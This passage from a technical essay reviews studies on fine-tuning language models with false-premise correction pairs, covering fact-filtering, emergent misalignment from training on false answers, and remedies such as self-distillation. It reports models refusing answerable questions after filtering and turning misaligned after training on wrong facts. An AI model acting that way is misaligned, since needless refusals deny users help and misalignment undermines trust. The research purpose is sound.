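In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edited the training answers to remove facts the model didn't know. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims. For every factual claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the model to be trained answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

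The researchers applied this to 3,468 general instructions and trained Qwen 3 4B on the result. When they asked the model for biographies of 500 people, 56 per cent of its statements were correct, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But much of this improvement came from the model saying less, since it declined 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 before, and made about half as many correct statements.

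The same training made the model refuse more questions with false premises, but also more answerable ones. On a balanced version of FalseQA, it refused 64 per cent of the false-premise questions, up from 57 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The precision figures imply that it also refused about 23 per cent of the answerable questions, up from about 12 per cent. The model did clearly worse on the weighted score, and d′, which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of question, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1.

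Applying this method to every correction pair would defeat the purpose of the pairs. If a model reliably names Edison as the inventor of the telephone, the filter would remove the correction because the model can't recall that Bell invented it. A sensible compromise is to keep the denial and the replacement fact and filter only the additional details. If the model doesn't know the date of Bell's patent, the answer can name Bell and omit the date. That corrects the user just as well and gives the model one fewer new fact to learn.

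#### Contradictory facts

Training can have wider effects if a model learns to state things it treats as false. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. None of these answers was harmful in itself, but the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. About 4 per cent of their answers were misaligned after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and more than 60 per cent were after training on the most absurd mathematics.

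Absurd and mildly wrong answers differ in other ways besides how strongly a model disbelieves them, so the researchers ran a second experiment on single facts. They chose 12 recent events for which the model clearly preferred the true outcome and trained it to assert a false one. They then probed the model's internal activations to measure how far it still represented the true outcome as more likely. The more of this original belief remained, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, although a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern. Models trained on true versions of the same data showed no increase in misalignment.

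Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a false fact. This implies a risk for correction pairs that target a model's firmly held errors. But the experiments did not test that case, because the model's original belief was always true. The risk may also be smaller for popular misconceptions, because ordinary text contains many refutations of them and the model has probably learned both the misconception and its correction.

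A mistaken correction pair, such as FalseQA's answer about carbon dioxide, matches the experiments much more closely. A model that has learned some chemistry would be trained to state something it treats as false. So a verification error could do more than teach the model one wrong answer, although a few such errors in a large data set may have no measurable effect.

The way the training data presented a false fact also mattered. In one version, the model asserted the false outcome without admitting that it was false. In another, the data described a world in which the outcome had happened. On 11 of the 12 facts, the second version caused less misalignment, and the models more often came to treat the false fact as true. By analogy, a correction that contradicts a model's knowledge may work better if the answer includes some of the evidence, such as the patent record, than if it only denies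 the claim. No experiment has tested this with true corrections. Including evidence also conflicts with the advice to leave out unfamiliar details, so the evidence should consist of facts the model already knows.

### Remedies and how well they work

Matched true examples are the best-supported remedy for false rejection. They reduced it in Murray and colleagues' experiments, and the paired questions in FalseQA let MACAW keep most of its accuracy on questions with true premises. In Cancer-Myth, school science questions did not reduce false rejection of ordinary questions about cancer, so matched examples must share both the subject and the form of the false ones. For the Edison pair, the question about when he invented the phonograph meets both conditions.

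The evidence for mixing formats is weaker, because none of these studies kept the number of denials fixed and varied only their form. Using several formats should make it harder for a model to link denial to one of them. But if every format always comes with a denial, the model can learn to deny in all of them, so each format needs both true and false claims.

Adding known facts to the mix does less than one might expect. Half of the training facts in the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues were already known, and the model still lost 15 points on the held-out facts. Becker and colleagues found something similar when they changed the share of known claims in the training answers and kept the number of refusals fixed:

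| Known share of factual claims in training | Correct statements in biographies | Requests declined, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

A mixture in which half the claims were known was hardly better than one with no known claims. But a model does retain known facts that are in the training data. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy at the end of training was 99 per cent on those facts and 78 per cent on the known facts left out. A developer should therefore include facts close to the corrections, because interference puts those facts most at risk. The question about the phonograph does so by covering something Edison did invent, and it also gives the model an example of a true premise.

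Kaplan and colleagues also tested changes to the training method. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93 per cent, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new facts. This method would suit corrections that draw on facts the model has already learned and fails to use, but not corrections that supply a missing fact. LoRA and other methods that restrict changes to the weights protected held-out facts less well, leaving accuracy between 78 and 84 per cent.

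Self-distillation worked better when the model had to learn new facts. The developer first trains the model briefly on known facts and saves a frozen copy. The rest of the training then adds a penalty for moving away from that copy's predictions:

L = L(answers) + λτ² KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)

KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and τ is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the comparison. With λ at 1 and τ at 0.5, the drop in accuracy on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation.

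Correction pairs conflict with this method because the frozen copy still accepts the false premise. Suppose that after "Thomas Edison" the frozen copy gives "did" a probability of 0.02 and "invented" 0.98. With the same settings, and with both terms counting equally at this token, the correction and the penalty balance when "did" reaches a probability of about 0.63. The denial would then be the most likely answer, but a model that samples its words would still accept the premise more than a third of the time. A developer can avoid this conflict by applying the penalty only to the ordinary examples in the mix.
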